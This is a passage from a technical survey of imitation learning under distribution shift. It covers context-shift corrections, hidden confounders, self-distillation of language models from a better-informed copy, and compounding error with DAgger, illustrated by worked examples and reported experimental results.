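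Drawing weights at random works poorly even in the three-state example. If 70 of 100 trajectories go to B, their total weight follows a Beta(70, 30) distribution, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.046. The required total of 0.3 is almost nine standard deviations below the mean, and the probability that a random draw gets that low is about 10⁻¹⁶. The lowest total in 10,000 draws would typically be about 0.51.

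More data make this worse, because individual weights average out over a larger group. With 1,000 trajectories in the same proportions, the required total is about 28 standard deviations from the mean. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but uniform sampling will almost never find them when the shift is large.

Tennenholtz and colleagues used Nevergrad, a gradient-free optimisation package, with a budget of 10,000, rather than relying on uniform draws alone. Such an optimiser can use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next weights. Even so, 100 trajectories mean 99 free weights, and the experiments measured task performance, which doesn't show how close the chosen weights came to the correct mix.

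Gradient methods are another option. For a fixed policy, the divergence is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm comes within ε of the best value of the corrected objective after on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Since the penalty is never negative, the resulting policy also earns within ε of the highest reward.

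The proof uses a general method from *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) for objectives that are convex in the occupancy measure. The method alternates between setting a cost for each state-action pair, based on the gradient of the objective at the average occupancy so far, and finding a policy that does well under those costs. Each round is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

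The rate comes from adding up the rounds:

1. After K rounds, the average occupancy has an error of order 1/√K, so reaching ε takes about 1/ε² rounds.
2. Round k solves its reinforcement learning problem to an accuracy of 1/√k. Since ordinary reinforcement learning needs samples in proportion to one over the accuracy squared, this takes a number of samples proportional to k.
3. Adding 1 + 2 + … + K gives a total of order K², or 1/ε⁴.

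Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 16. The rate also omits factors for the number of states, the number of actions and the mixing time. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies' occupancies, so using it means picking a policy at random from all the rounds for each episode. Zahavy and colleagues also assume that costs are bounded, which can fail for the Kullback–Leibler divergence if the learner does something that never appears in the expert data.

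The theorem doesn't show that expert data speed up learning, a question Tennenholtz and colleagues leave open. Zahavy and colleagues cite a method for ordinary reinforcement learning, without expert data, that needs on the order of 1/ε² samples. At ε = 0.1, that rate contributes a factor of 100, compared with 10,000 for the theorem's rate. Both are upper limits, so the comparison doesn't show that expert data slow learning down either. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact best mix in every round, which it may not do with sampling or a limited search.

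When the expert data has no covariate shift, demonstrations provably speed up reinforcement learning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) penalises a policy for departing from one cloned from N demonstrations, and shows that learning a policy within ε of optimal then takes on the order of 1/(ε²·N) samples from the environment. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the bound on samples.

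The results are less encouraging when the recordings come from an environment with different dynamics. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, without further conditions, such data can't reduce the number of interactions needed in the worst case, even if the two environments are similar.

One such condition is a known limit on the difference in dynamics. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, let ν be a limit on the sum of the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities. They measure how much reward the learner loses while it learns, and how much of that loss the recorded data can save. For an action that falls short of the best one by Δ, in a task with H steps, the guaranteed saving is proportional to

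max{ 1 − H·ν̃/Δ, 0 }², where ν̃ = max{ H²·ν, H³·ν² }.

With H = 10 and Δ = 1, the saving falls to a quarter of its full size at ν = 0.0005 and to zero at ν = 0.001. These limits are very strict, partly because they must hold in the worst case and partly because errors in the dynamics build up over the steps. In the matching lower bound, the saving disappears at ν = 0.01. Wu and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee an improvement over learning from interaction alone without some prior knowledge of the shift, which extends an earlier result for one-step problems to this setting.

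Context shift is a different problem, because the dynamics within each context stay the same. But corrective trajectory sampling does not require a limit on the shift either, so it probably has no general guarantee of faster learning.

### Assistive robots and recommendations

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested whether the expert data help on four simulated tasks: feeding, dressing and bathing a patient, and giving them a drink. The expert learned from a detailed reward that included the distance to the goal. The learner's reward left out that distance, which made the tasks harder to learn from rewards alone.

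The experiments compared corrective trajectory sampling with ordinary sampling of the expert data, and with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without expert data. Each comparison used shift strengths β of 0.3 and 0.8 and averaged results over five random seeds. Expert data, with or without the correction, led to better policies than reinforcement learning alone in all four tasks. The shift strongly affected how often the robot reached its goal in feeding, drinking and dressing, and correcting for it could improve performance considerably.

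Uncorrected data helped even though they bias the objective, because the bias matters most once the learner is already fairly good. A learner that can't yet get the spoon near a patient's mouth can benefit from recordings of patients who differ from those it will feed.

The correction may have mattered more because of how they set λ. They adjusted it during training so that the imitation term and the reward contributed equally on average. The pull towards the expert data therefore stayed strong as the learner improved, whereas it would have faded under a loosening constraint. Comparing corrective sampling with uncorrected data and a fading penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from finding a better mix.

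In the recommender experiment without rewards, completely reversing the user features led to the worst possible policy. When the experiment was repeated with rewards and a strong shift, the learner used the expert data to improve its learning. The reward prevents the worst outcome here because a policy that gives people the wrong recommendations now earns a low reward, even if it matches the expert data.

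### More recent work on demonstrations and rewards

A robotics experiment closely parallels reweighting trajectories. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a task in which the demonstrations contained two strategies, sliding an object and picking it up, but sliding was far more common. A policy trained on all of them only slid the object. When the experimenters changed how mass was distributed in the bin, sliding became unreliable and the policy failed every time. A method called Cupid traced these failures to the demonstrations that had influenced them and removed those demonstrations. A policy trained on the rest succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. This worked only because the data already included the better strategy, much as corrective trajectory sampling needs recordings from every context that occurs at deployment.

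Other methods use rewards to learn behavior that the demonstrations don't contain. In residual reinforcement learning, a policy trained from demonstrations stays fixed, and a second policy learns from rewards to correct the first policy's actions. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) reports that corrections learned in simulation led a real robot to turn a cube before grasping it, a strategy absent from the demonstrations. A penalty for departing from the expert's occupancy would discourage such a strategy.

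*VLaRL* (2026) tested this kind of correction on real objects not used in training. Success at pushing blocks rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 attempts, and at stacking cups from 22 to 25 out of 40. Chance could explain both differences, especially the one for cups. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), three training methods did about equally well at picking and placing familiar objects. With new objects and starting positions, a policy trained only to imitate real demonstrations did much worse, while one that combined real demonstrations with reinforcement learning in simulation declined the least.

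Rewards do not always add much. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared demonstrations and rewards for training a language model, measuring average reward on difficult tasks within the training distribution and on tasks outside it.

| Training | Difficult familiar tasks | Tasks outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
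| Rewards only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then rewards | 0.830 | 0.858 |

In the main comparison on 168 tasks outside the training distribution, adding rewards after demonstrations improved results by 0.33 percentage points (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68). The demonstrations evidently carried over well to the new tasks, so there was little left for the rewards to improve. The reinforcement learning stage was also short, at 60 steps when it started from the untrained model, so longer training might have helped more.

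How well demonstrations work also depends on how closely the expert resembles the learner. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) found that methods that rely heavily on imitation can gain more when the expert's style is similar to that of the language model being trained. A smaller, three-billion-parameter model was more likely to collapse when trained on the same expert data. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning was unstable, but adjusting the weight of the imitation term during training kept learning stable.

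## An expert who sees what the learner never sees

A carer who dresses a patient may feel a slight tremor through the patient's arm. A robot with only a camera may miss this context, both in the recordings of the carer and when it dresses patients itself. Such an expert is generally not realizable, because even a learner that knew the expert's rule for every context wouldn't know which context it was in.

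### Cloning an average of the expert

Behavioural cloning fits the distribution of recorded actions in each state. When the recordings pool several contexts, that distribution is

π̄(a | s) = Σ_x P_e(x | s) · π_E(a | s, x),

where P_e(x | s) is the share of recorded visits to s that come from context x. The average loss in s is −Σ_a π̄(a | s) · log π(a | s). This equals the entropy of π̄ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π̄ and the learner's policy π. The learner can change only the divergence, which is zero exactly when π equals π̄. With unlimited data, cloning therefore produces the expert's behaviour averaged over the data mix.

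In a one-step task, action a gives a reward of 1 in context x1, b gives 1 in x2, and c gives 0.6 in both. An expert who sees the context plays a in x1 and b in x2. The clone can't see the context, so if x1 makes up 70% of the data, it plays a 70% of the time and b 30%. Its expected reward is 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58 under the data mix, but falls to 0.3 · 0.7 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.42 if x1 makes up only 30% of deployment.

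| Policy | Earns at 70% x1 | Earns at 30% x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, who sees the context | 1 | 1 |
| Clone | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Always the most common recorded action, a | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Always c | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The clone never plays c because an informed expert never needs it, even though c earns more than the clone does under both mixes. A blindfolded expert facing an even mix would have demonstrated c, much as the people who inserted pegs without seeing the hole demonstrated how to explore.

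Correcting the shift by labelling the recordings with their contexts and reweighting them to the deployment mix would still leave the clone earning less than c. It would play a 30% of the time and b 70%, for a return of 0.58. Occupancy matching gives the same policy as cloning here, because a learner that can't see the context can reproduce the recorded frequencies in only one way.

### When an uninformed learner can match the expert

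Missing information does not always matter. If the expert plays a in x1 and b in x2 only out of habit, and each action yields the same reward in both contexts, the clone gets exactly the reward the expert got in the recordings. Problems arise when the hidden variable is what statisticians call a confounder, meaning that it influences both the expert's action and the outcome of that action.

The learner may also observe something that stands in for the hidden variable. A driver may hear an ambulance that the car's camera doesn't record, but if the cars ahead pull over, the learner can respond to them instead.

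Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out general conditions of this kind in two papers (2020, 2021). *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) explains that the conditions concern the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. If the graph satisfies them, an imitator can match the expert's performance exactly, a property called imitability. It does this by backdoor adjustment, conditioning on observed variables that account for every non-causal link between the action and the outcome.

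The same two papers contain impossibility results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) summarise the core of the argument in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. If a feature influences the expert's behaviour and nothing else in the state reflects it, the learner may be unable to connect the expert's actions with anything it observes.

In the payoff table, the expert earns 1 under the data mix, but a policy that can't see the context earns at most 0.7, so no method can match the expert. The data also don't show which uninformed policy is best, because the expert would act the same whether c's reward were 0.6 or 0. At an even mix, c is the best uninformed choice if its reward is 0.6 and the worst if it is 0. More recordings would not settle the question, but trying c once and seeing the reward would.

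### Noise that the expert cannot see either

Some hidden variables influence the recorded actions without the expert's knowledge. Shao and colleagues give the example of airline tickets. Experts set a profit margin using what they know about seasons and events, which the data omit. Operating costs that the experts don't yet know then also affect the price. The model is

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + n_t,

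where u_t is what the expert sees and the learner does not, and n_t is noise that neither of them sees, with an average of zero. A good learner would infer as much as it can about u_t and ignore n_t.

Cloning from the history h_t, meaning all earlier states and actions and the current state, mixes the two:

E[a_t | h_t] = E[π_E(s_t, u_t) | h_t] + E[n_t | h_t].

Suppose the experts intend a price of 200, but an unexpected cost raises it to 220 every day for a week. Yesterday's price then helps predict today's, so the clone learns to keep the extra 20 as if the experts had chosen it.

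Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at two steps is independent if the steps are at least k apart. The history up to step t − k then contains no information about the current noise, so the right policy satisfies

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

The older history is what economists call an instrument, because it is related to the current situation but not to the noise. The method first fits a model that predicts the next k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on the predicted histories and actions, which are unrelated to the noise that actually occurred.

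The experiments used 40 expert trajectories of 500 steps each. In a simulated ticket market, the method earned more than the other learners, while ordinary cloning did about as badly as a random policy, with or without access to the history. The method also did best in three simulated movement tasks with a target speed that only the expert could see. Its advantage shrank when the noise lasted longer. With k = 20 in the ticket market, it did little better than a method that doesn't try to infer the expert's private information, because a history 20 steps old reveals little about that information.

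Shao and colleagues also prove that, over T steps, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T² · (c·e·ν + 2δ).

Here e is the error left after training, ν is larger for weaker instruments, and c depends on the distribution of the noise. The last term, δ, is an upper limit on how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal. More data can reduce e but not δ. For 500 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.001, so its main use is to show which quantities matter.

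The method also needs a value for k, which data generally cannot confirm. It assumes that noise is added to the action, and Shao and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails in health care.

### Reading one's own actions as evidence

When the context stays fixed for a whole episode, a learner may be able to work it out from the history. Cloning from histories again produces an average of the expert, with the history in place of the state:

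π̄(a | h) = Σ_x P_e(x | h) · π_E(a | s, x).

The weights P_e(x | h) are the probabilities of each context x given that the expert produced the history h. At deployment the learner produces the history, and Swamy and colleagues show that this difference can ruin the policy's performance.

If the expert acted, Bayes' rule gives the same formula as for recovering the context of a recorded trajectory:

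P_off(x | h) ∝ ρ_e(x) · P(s_1 | x) · Π_i π_E(a_i | s_i, x) · P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, x).

If the learner acted, each factor π_E(a_i | s_i, x) becomes π(a_i | h_i). The learner chose a_i without seeing x, so this factor is the same for every context and cancels when we scale the probabilities to sum to one. That leaves

P_on(x | h) ∝ ρ_o(x) · P(s_1 | x) · Π_i P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, x).

The learner therefore gets evidence about the context only from what happens after its actions, not from the actions themselves. Offline imitation uses the first formula and treats each past action as if an informed expert had chosen it. Swamy and colleagues assume the same mix of contexts in both formulas. If the mixes differ, the offline learner also starts from the wrong mix, but that error enters the formula only once, whereas the mistake about actions recurs at every step.

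The test was a bandit, a task with a single state and, in this case, five actions, called arms. In each episode one arm is correct, chosen with equal probability. After every pull the learner sees whether the arm was correct, but this feedback is wrong with a fixed probability. The expert knows the correct arm and pulls it unless it makes a mistake and pulls one of the other four at random.

Suppose the feedback is wrong 30% of the time and the expert errs 20% of the time, pulling the correct arm with probability 0.8 and each other arm with probability 0.05. An offline learner that pulls an arm at random then multiplies the odds that this arm is correct, rather than any particular other arm, by 16 just because it pulled the arm. Negative feedback multiplies those odds by only 3/7.

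| Probability that the pulled arm is correct | Correct formula | Offline formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 20% | 20% |
| After negative feedback | 10% | 63% |
| After positive feedback | 37% | 90% |

The offline learner thus becomes more confident in the arm it pulled, even when the feedback is negative. It is then likely to pull the same arm again, and it treats that pull as more evidence for the arm.

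Let r be the ratio from the expert's choices, 16, and f the ratio from the feedback, 7/3. On average, a belief in a wrong arm keeps strengthening if r is greater than f and weakens if r is smaller. With an expert who errs 20% of the time, the offline learner therefore recovers only if the feedback is wrong less than once in 17 pulls. If the expert errs half the time, r falls to 4, and the learner recovers if the feedback is wrong less than once in five pulls. A less reliable expert is safer to imitate in this respect, because its choices reveal less about the context.

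The experiments show the same kind of sharp boundary. Swamy and colleagues computed both policies directly from the two formulas and ran them for 2,000 steps, averaging over 100 trials. Where the offline learner failed, it picked an arm at random and kept returning to it, so it was correct one time in five, no better than chance. The on-policy learner, which uses the second formula, matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Feedback that is wrong exactly half the time carries none, so no method can use it to identify the correct arm.

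They also prove a more general result about average reward over very long episodes. For on-policy methods, the gap between learner and expert depends only on errors that persist, so early mistakes stop mattering. The bound for offline methods adds up the errors from all steps, and in some problems the loss is that large. The on-policy learner matches the expert if the history eventually identifies the context and early mistakes are not too costly to correct. The three-state example fails the second condition because an agent that has gone to B can never leave, even if it immediately learns that C was right.

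Neural networks trained on two simulated running tasks showed a similar difference. The expert could see a target speed. In one task the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target, and in the other it saw the target only from step 200. Giving the cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its average reward. History caused no such sharp drop with DAgger, an on-policy method in which the expert supplies actions for the states the learner reaches, and it eventually improved DAgger's predictions of the expert's actions. Each result comes from only four runs, but engineers have seen cloned driving policies repeat steering, braking and acceleration in the same way.

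### Measurements that change between hospitals

A learner that can't observe the context may still have an imperfect measurement of it, such as a laboratory test. Bo and Ghassami study what happens when the measurement changes between the data and deployment, for example because two hospitals calibrate a device differently.

Suppose 30% of patients are severely ill, and an expert treats exactly those patients. At the first hospital, a test reads high for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Of the patients with a high reading, 79% are severely ill, so a clone that takes the expert's most common action treats all of them. At the second hospital, the test reads high for 60% of mild cases. Only 39% of patients with a high reading there are severely ill, but the clone still treats them all.

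| Policy | Wrong decisions, first hospital | Wrong decisions, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every patient with a high reading | 10% | 45% |
| Ignore the test and treat nobody | 30% | 30% |

The expert's rule and the frequency of severe illness are the same at both hospitals. The failure comes entirely from the test.

Leaving the measurement out does not make cloning safe either. A cloned policy that uses only the patient's recorded state, such as heart rate, depends on what share of patients in that state are severely ill. That share can differ at another hospital if the illness affects heart rate differently there, even if the illness is equally common.

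Bo and Ghassami instead use the target described earlier, the expert's most common action across the population. Let U be the hidden variable. Cloning weights the expert's possible actions by the distribution of U among patients with the same state, or the same state and measurement, whereas the proposed target uses the distribution of U among all patients. It describes what the expert would do if we could set a patient's state to s without changing U.

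The data don't include U, so the method estimates this target from two imperfect signs of U, the measurement and the patient's previous state. For example, suppose the first hospital uses its test on patients now in state s who were previously in one of two states. In the first group 60% are severely ill, and in the second 20%. The learner can't observe those figures, but it observes that the expert treats 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, and that the test reads high for 58% and 26%. The treatment rate therefore rises by 1.25 percentage points for each one-point increase in the share of high readings. Among all patients, 34% have high readings, which is 24 points below the first group. The learner infers that the expert would treat 60 − 1.25 · 24 = 30% of the population in state s, which equals the share with severe illness.

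The calculation works only if the two groups differ in how many patients are severely ill, and if the test depends on the illness but not otherwise on the patient's state. With more than two levels of illness, the measurement and the previous state must take at least as many values as U does.

Bo and Ghassami first tested the method on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 training examples. Cloning from the state alone got noticeably worse when the relation between the state and U changed. Cloning that also used the measurement got worse when the measurement changed. The new method's error stayed almost the same in both cases.

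A second test used hourly records from intensive care, with five vital signs as the state and blood lactate level as the hidden variable. The records don't include the clinicians' treatments, so Bo and Ghassami simulated an expert who chose among three levels of support. They also created the shifts, for example by selecting test patients with longer stays and by changing the noise in the lactate measurement. The change in patients made the cloned policies' errors larger and more variable, and the change in noise sharply worsened the policy that used the measurement. The new method had lower errors and remained stable.

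These errors are disagreements with a simulated expert, not harm to patients. To be robust, the new policy also ignores the current measurement even when it is reliable, which would triple the share of wrong decisions at the first hospital in the example. Bo and Ghassami prove that, without a shift, cloning gives the best prediction of the expert's action from whatever inputs it uses. Their target therefore makes most sense where there is good reason to expect the measurement to change.

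### Language models that learn from a better-informed copy

A recent way of training language models creates the same mismatch on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also includes extra information, such as a worked solution. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer.
2. At each point in that answer, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.
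3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student trains on text it generates, so it learns what to do in the states it reaches. But it still has to imitate a teacher that has information the student will not have.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the student's best fit is once again an average. Let z be the problem and the text so far, R the reference solution, A the next token, q the teacher's distribution over it and p the student's. Write q̄ for the average of q over the solutions the teacher might have seen. Then

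E_R[ KL(q(· | z, R) ‖ p(· | z)) ] = KL(q̄(· | z) ‖ p(· | z)) + I(A; R | z).

The first term on the right is zero when the student matches the average teacher. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's choice of token reveals about the solution it saw. The student can't reduce this term because it doesn't depend on p. For the expert in the payoff table, with the context in place of R, the mutual information is 0.61 nats, which is also the lowest loss a clone can reach.

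Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *Self-Distilled RLVR* and argue that it explains a failure during self-distillation. Over 100 training steps, an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model increasingly mentioned a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

According to Yang and colleagues, each training step uses one particular solution, so it pulls the student towards that solution as well as towards the average. These extra pulls cancel on average, but not necessarily within a single training run. Once the student is close to the average teacher, the extra pulls outweigh the pull towards the average, and the student starts to learn accidental links between problems and their solutions.

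To avoid this, Yang and colleagues let a reward for correct final answers decide whether each token becomes more or less likely. The teacher affects only the size of the change. On five benchmarks, the average scores were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49 |
| Self-distillation | 52.49 |
| Rewards only | 53.86 |
| Rewards, with the teacher setting the size of changes | 56.18 |

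The missing information may not be the only reason self-distillation scored lower. Its learning rate, taken from its original recipe, was ten times that of the two methods with rewards.

The theorem also treats the solution as uncertain, whereas each training problem comes with one fixed solution. Hossain and colleagues point out that a capable enough student could in principle infer what the teacher saw. In their experiments, the teacher's advantage shrank as model size increased. They cut off attempts partway through and let the model continue. When the original attempt had failed, a model with 1.7 billion parameters recovered in 77% of cases with the solution in its prompt and 37% without it. A model with 4 billion parameters recovered in 67% and 50% of cases. When the original attempt had succeeded, the solution made little difference, raising the smaller model's success rate from 95%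 to 99%.

The teacher therefore relies on its extra information mainly after the student has gone wrong. In both models, about 70% of the attempts used in ordinary self-distillation never reached a correct answer. Hossain and colleagues changed the method to train only on attempts that reached a correct answer. They also replaced the reference solution in the teacher's prompt with another of the student's attempts, usually an unsuccessful one. The table gives average scores on three mathematics competitions.

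| Model size | Before training | Self-distillation | Correct attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.10 | 40.15 | 40.74 |
| 4 billion | 59.86 | 61.84 | 63.70 |
| 8 billion | 62.64 | 62.78 | 65.83 |

The gain from ordinary self-distillation falls from 3.05 points to 1.98 and then to 0.14, while the modified method gains more than 3 points at every size. Most scores come from a single training run, and the difference between the methods at 1.7 billion parameters could be due to chance. The modified method also generated about 16 times as many tokens at that size. More than 60% of the original attempts hit a length limit, so some of the improvement may come from training on finished answers rather than from closing the information gap.

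### Whether the missing information causes the harm

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, doubt that the content of the solution is the main cause. They limited the length of the student's attempts during training, varied what the teacher saw, and measured the average change in score for five models on competition mathematics.

| Teacher sees | Limit of 256 tokens | Limit of 1,024 tokens |
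|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The correct answer did more harm than a solution to a different problem. In a further test on one small model, training raised the score from 34.0 to 39.9 when the teacher was shown correct answers, and to 40.8 and 42.2 when it was shown wrong ones.

The style of the teacher's reasoning could matter much more. Some models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. When students that reasoned at length learned from a teacher that answered directly, their average score fell by 16.9 points. When students that answered directly learned from a teacher that reasoned at length, their average rose from 53.5 to 56.2 in a final test that allowed lengthy reasoning. Removing the solution from the teacher's prompt lowered this result only slightly,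 to 55.4. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that, in their smallest model, the template for lengthy reasoning accounted for 55% of the difference between teacher and student, and the content of the solution for about 30%.

These findings are compatible with the theorem, because the mutual information measures only what the student cannot copy. The student can copy the teacher's average behaviour, but that behaviour may not be good for a model without the solution. Similarly, the clone in the payoff table matches its target exactly and still never plays c. If the prompt changes the teacher's style in the same way for every solution, the mutual information is zero, but the student can still learn a worse style.

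*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews several explanations, one of which closely resembles the case of c. A teacher that has seen the solution rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then loses the habit of reconsidering, which it needs when it doesn't know the answer. Studies in the review found that extra information harmed models trained to reason at length but helped those trained to follow instructions.

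Another explanation is that the solutions shown to the teacher are mostly common ones, so rarer correct approaches disappear. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which an eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. They add that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's range of solutions even without a teacher. They also warn that a typical competition has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by more than three points. A difference of a point or two between single training runs is therefore weak evidence for any of these explanations.

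Self-distillation can still be useful when it works, because it takes little compute. Li and colleagues used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 50 steps, which raised the model's score from 34.0 to 38.0 and took 0.66 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 37.1 and took 114 hours. But the same self-distillation procedure lowered the scores of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by 2.2 and 3.3 points.

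Robert and Qader suggest a rule from robotics: showing a teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. In one driving system, the teacher saw the exact layout of the scene and the student had only a camera. Imitation worked because the student could recover the layout from the images.

Tasks that use software tools may satisfy this rule more often than math problems do, because the student can look up what it doesn't know. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips and serve an online shop's customers. The teacher saw information from a stronger model's successful attempts, such as which tools it had used. A student without this information could still ask the customer or search the records.

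Their main method also trains the teacher. It rewards the teacher for completing the task and penalises behaviour that the student would be unlikely to produce, so the teacher learns to use its information in ways the student can follow. Across several models and benchmarks, the method worked better than the usual sequence of imitation and then reinforcement learning, even when that sequence had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. On-policy self-distillation combined with rewards also did better in some cases.

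A penalty on an informed expert could make it demonstrate the safe action, c. If the two contexts in the payoff table are equally likely, an expert that had to act the same way in both would earn 0.5 from a or b and 0.6 from c.

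## Shift caused by the learner's own errors

A cloned policy can fail even when the data and deployment have the same mix of contexts and the learner sees everything the expert sees, because its own mistakes take it to states the expert rarely visited. For example, a car that drifts towards the edge of the road has to steer back, but recordings of a good driver contain few examples of steering back. Researchers call the resulting growth in mistakes compounding error.

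In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the harm caused by the learner's own errors. The bound grows with the square of the task's length. Work since 2024 has shown that behavioral cloning can avoid this growth under certain assumptions, and has examined what happens when each one fails.

### How one mistake leads to others

Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states the expert visits. The clone's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²·ε. For a deterministic expert, the argument has three steps:

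1. Until its first mistake, the clone follows the same path as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the clone's error rate at that step in the expert's states.
2. After the first mistake, the clone may pay a cost of 1 at every remaining step, while the expert might have paid nothing. The extra cost is at most T.
3. Adding up the steps gives T·(ε_1 + … + ε_T), which equals T·T·ε.

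For example, suppose the task has 100 steps and the clone has a 1% chance of erring at each step while it is on the right path. If it can never recover, the probability that it is still on the path after t steps is 0.99^t. The expected number of wrong steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over all 100 steps, which is about 37. If the clone can undo every mistake before the next step, the expected number is 1.

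| Error rate | Steps | Wrong steps without recovery | Wrong steps with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

If the learner cannot recover from an error, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps at an error rate of 0.1%. At 1%, the number grows more slowly because most episodes have already gone wrong by step 100.

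Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier example in which the clone predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This is the number when each new error switches a two-valued prediction between right and wrong, so a second error cancels the first. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, it is about 29. Accidental recovery therefore helps only a little.

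### Training in the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that can be much smaller: the learner's extra cost is at most u·T·ε. Here ε is now the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To see why, suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Increasing t from 0 to T moves from the expert making every decision to the learner making every decision. Each one-step increase changes a single decision, in a state that the learner has reached. This adds at most u to the cost, and only if the learner's action differs from the expert's. Over all T steps, the total increase is at most u·T·ε.

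If the expert can undo any mistake immediately, u is 1 and the bound for the example is 1. If the expert needs five penalized steps to get back on the path, the bound is 5. If a car that leaves the road can never return, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Training on states the learner visits therefore helps most when the expert knows how to recover and the clone does not.

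DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues propose for this. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

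The expert may also take some of the actions in the early rounds, when the learner would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions whose losses change from round to round. In round i, a policy's loss is its error rate in the states that the current policy, π_i, reaches. After each round, DAgger picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far. For suitable losses (Ross and colleagues assume strongly convex ones), the average loss of the policies it picks approaches ε_N, the lowest average loss that any single policy achieves over all N rounds. Since each π_i's loss in round i is its error rate in the states it reaches itself, at least one of these policies has an error rate in its own states no higher than that average. With a number of rounds roughly proportional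 to u·T, some policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most u·T·ε_N plus a constant.

ε_N can be larger than the clone's error rate on the original recordings, since one policy now has to fit the expert in more varied states. DAgger improves the guarantee when this increase is small compared with the cost of compounding.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. The learner imitated a human's steering using a linear function of the pixels in a small image. More laps from the human did not improve cloning, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. An earlier method, which samples from a mixture of all its past policies to act, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

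In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck and travelled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the learner read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess as an input. Accuracy was 82% without the previous letter, 83.6% for a clone trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% for DAgger. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a mistake changed the next input only slightly.

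### Three regimes of difficulty

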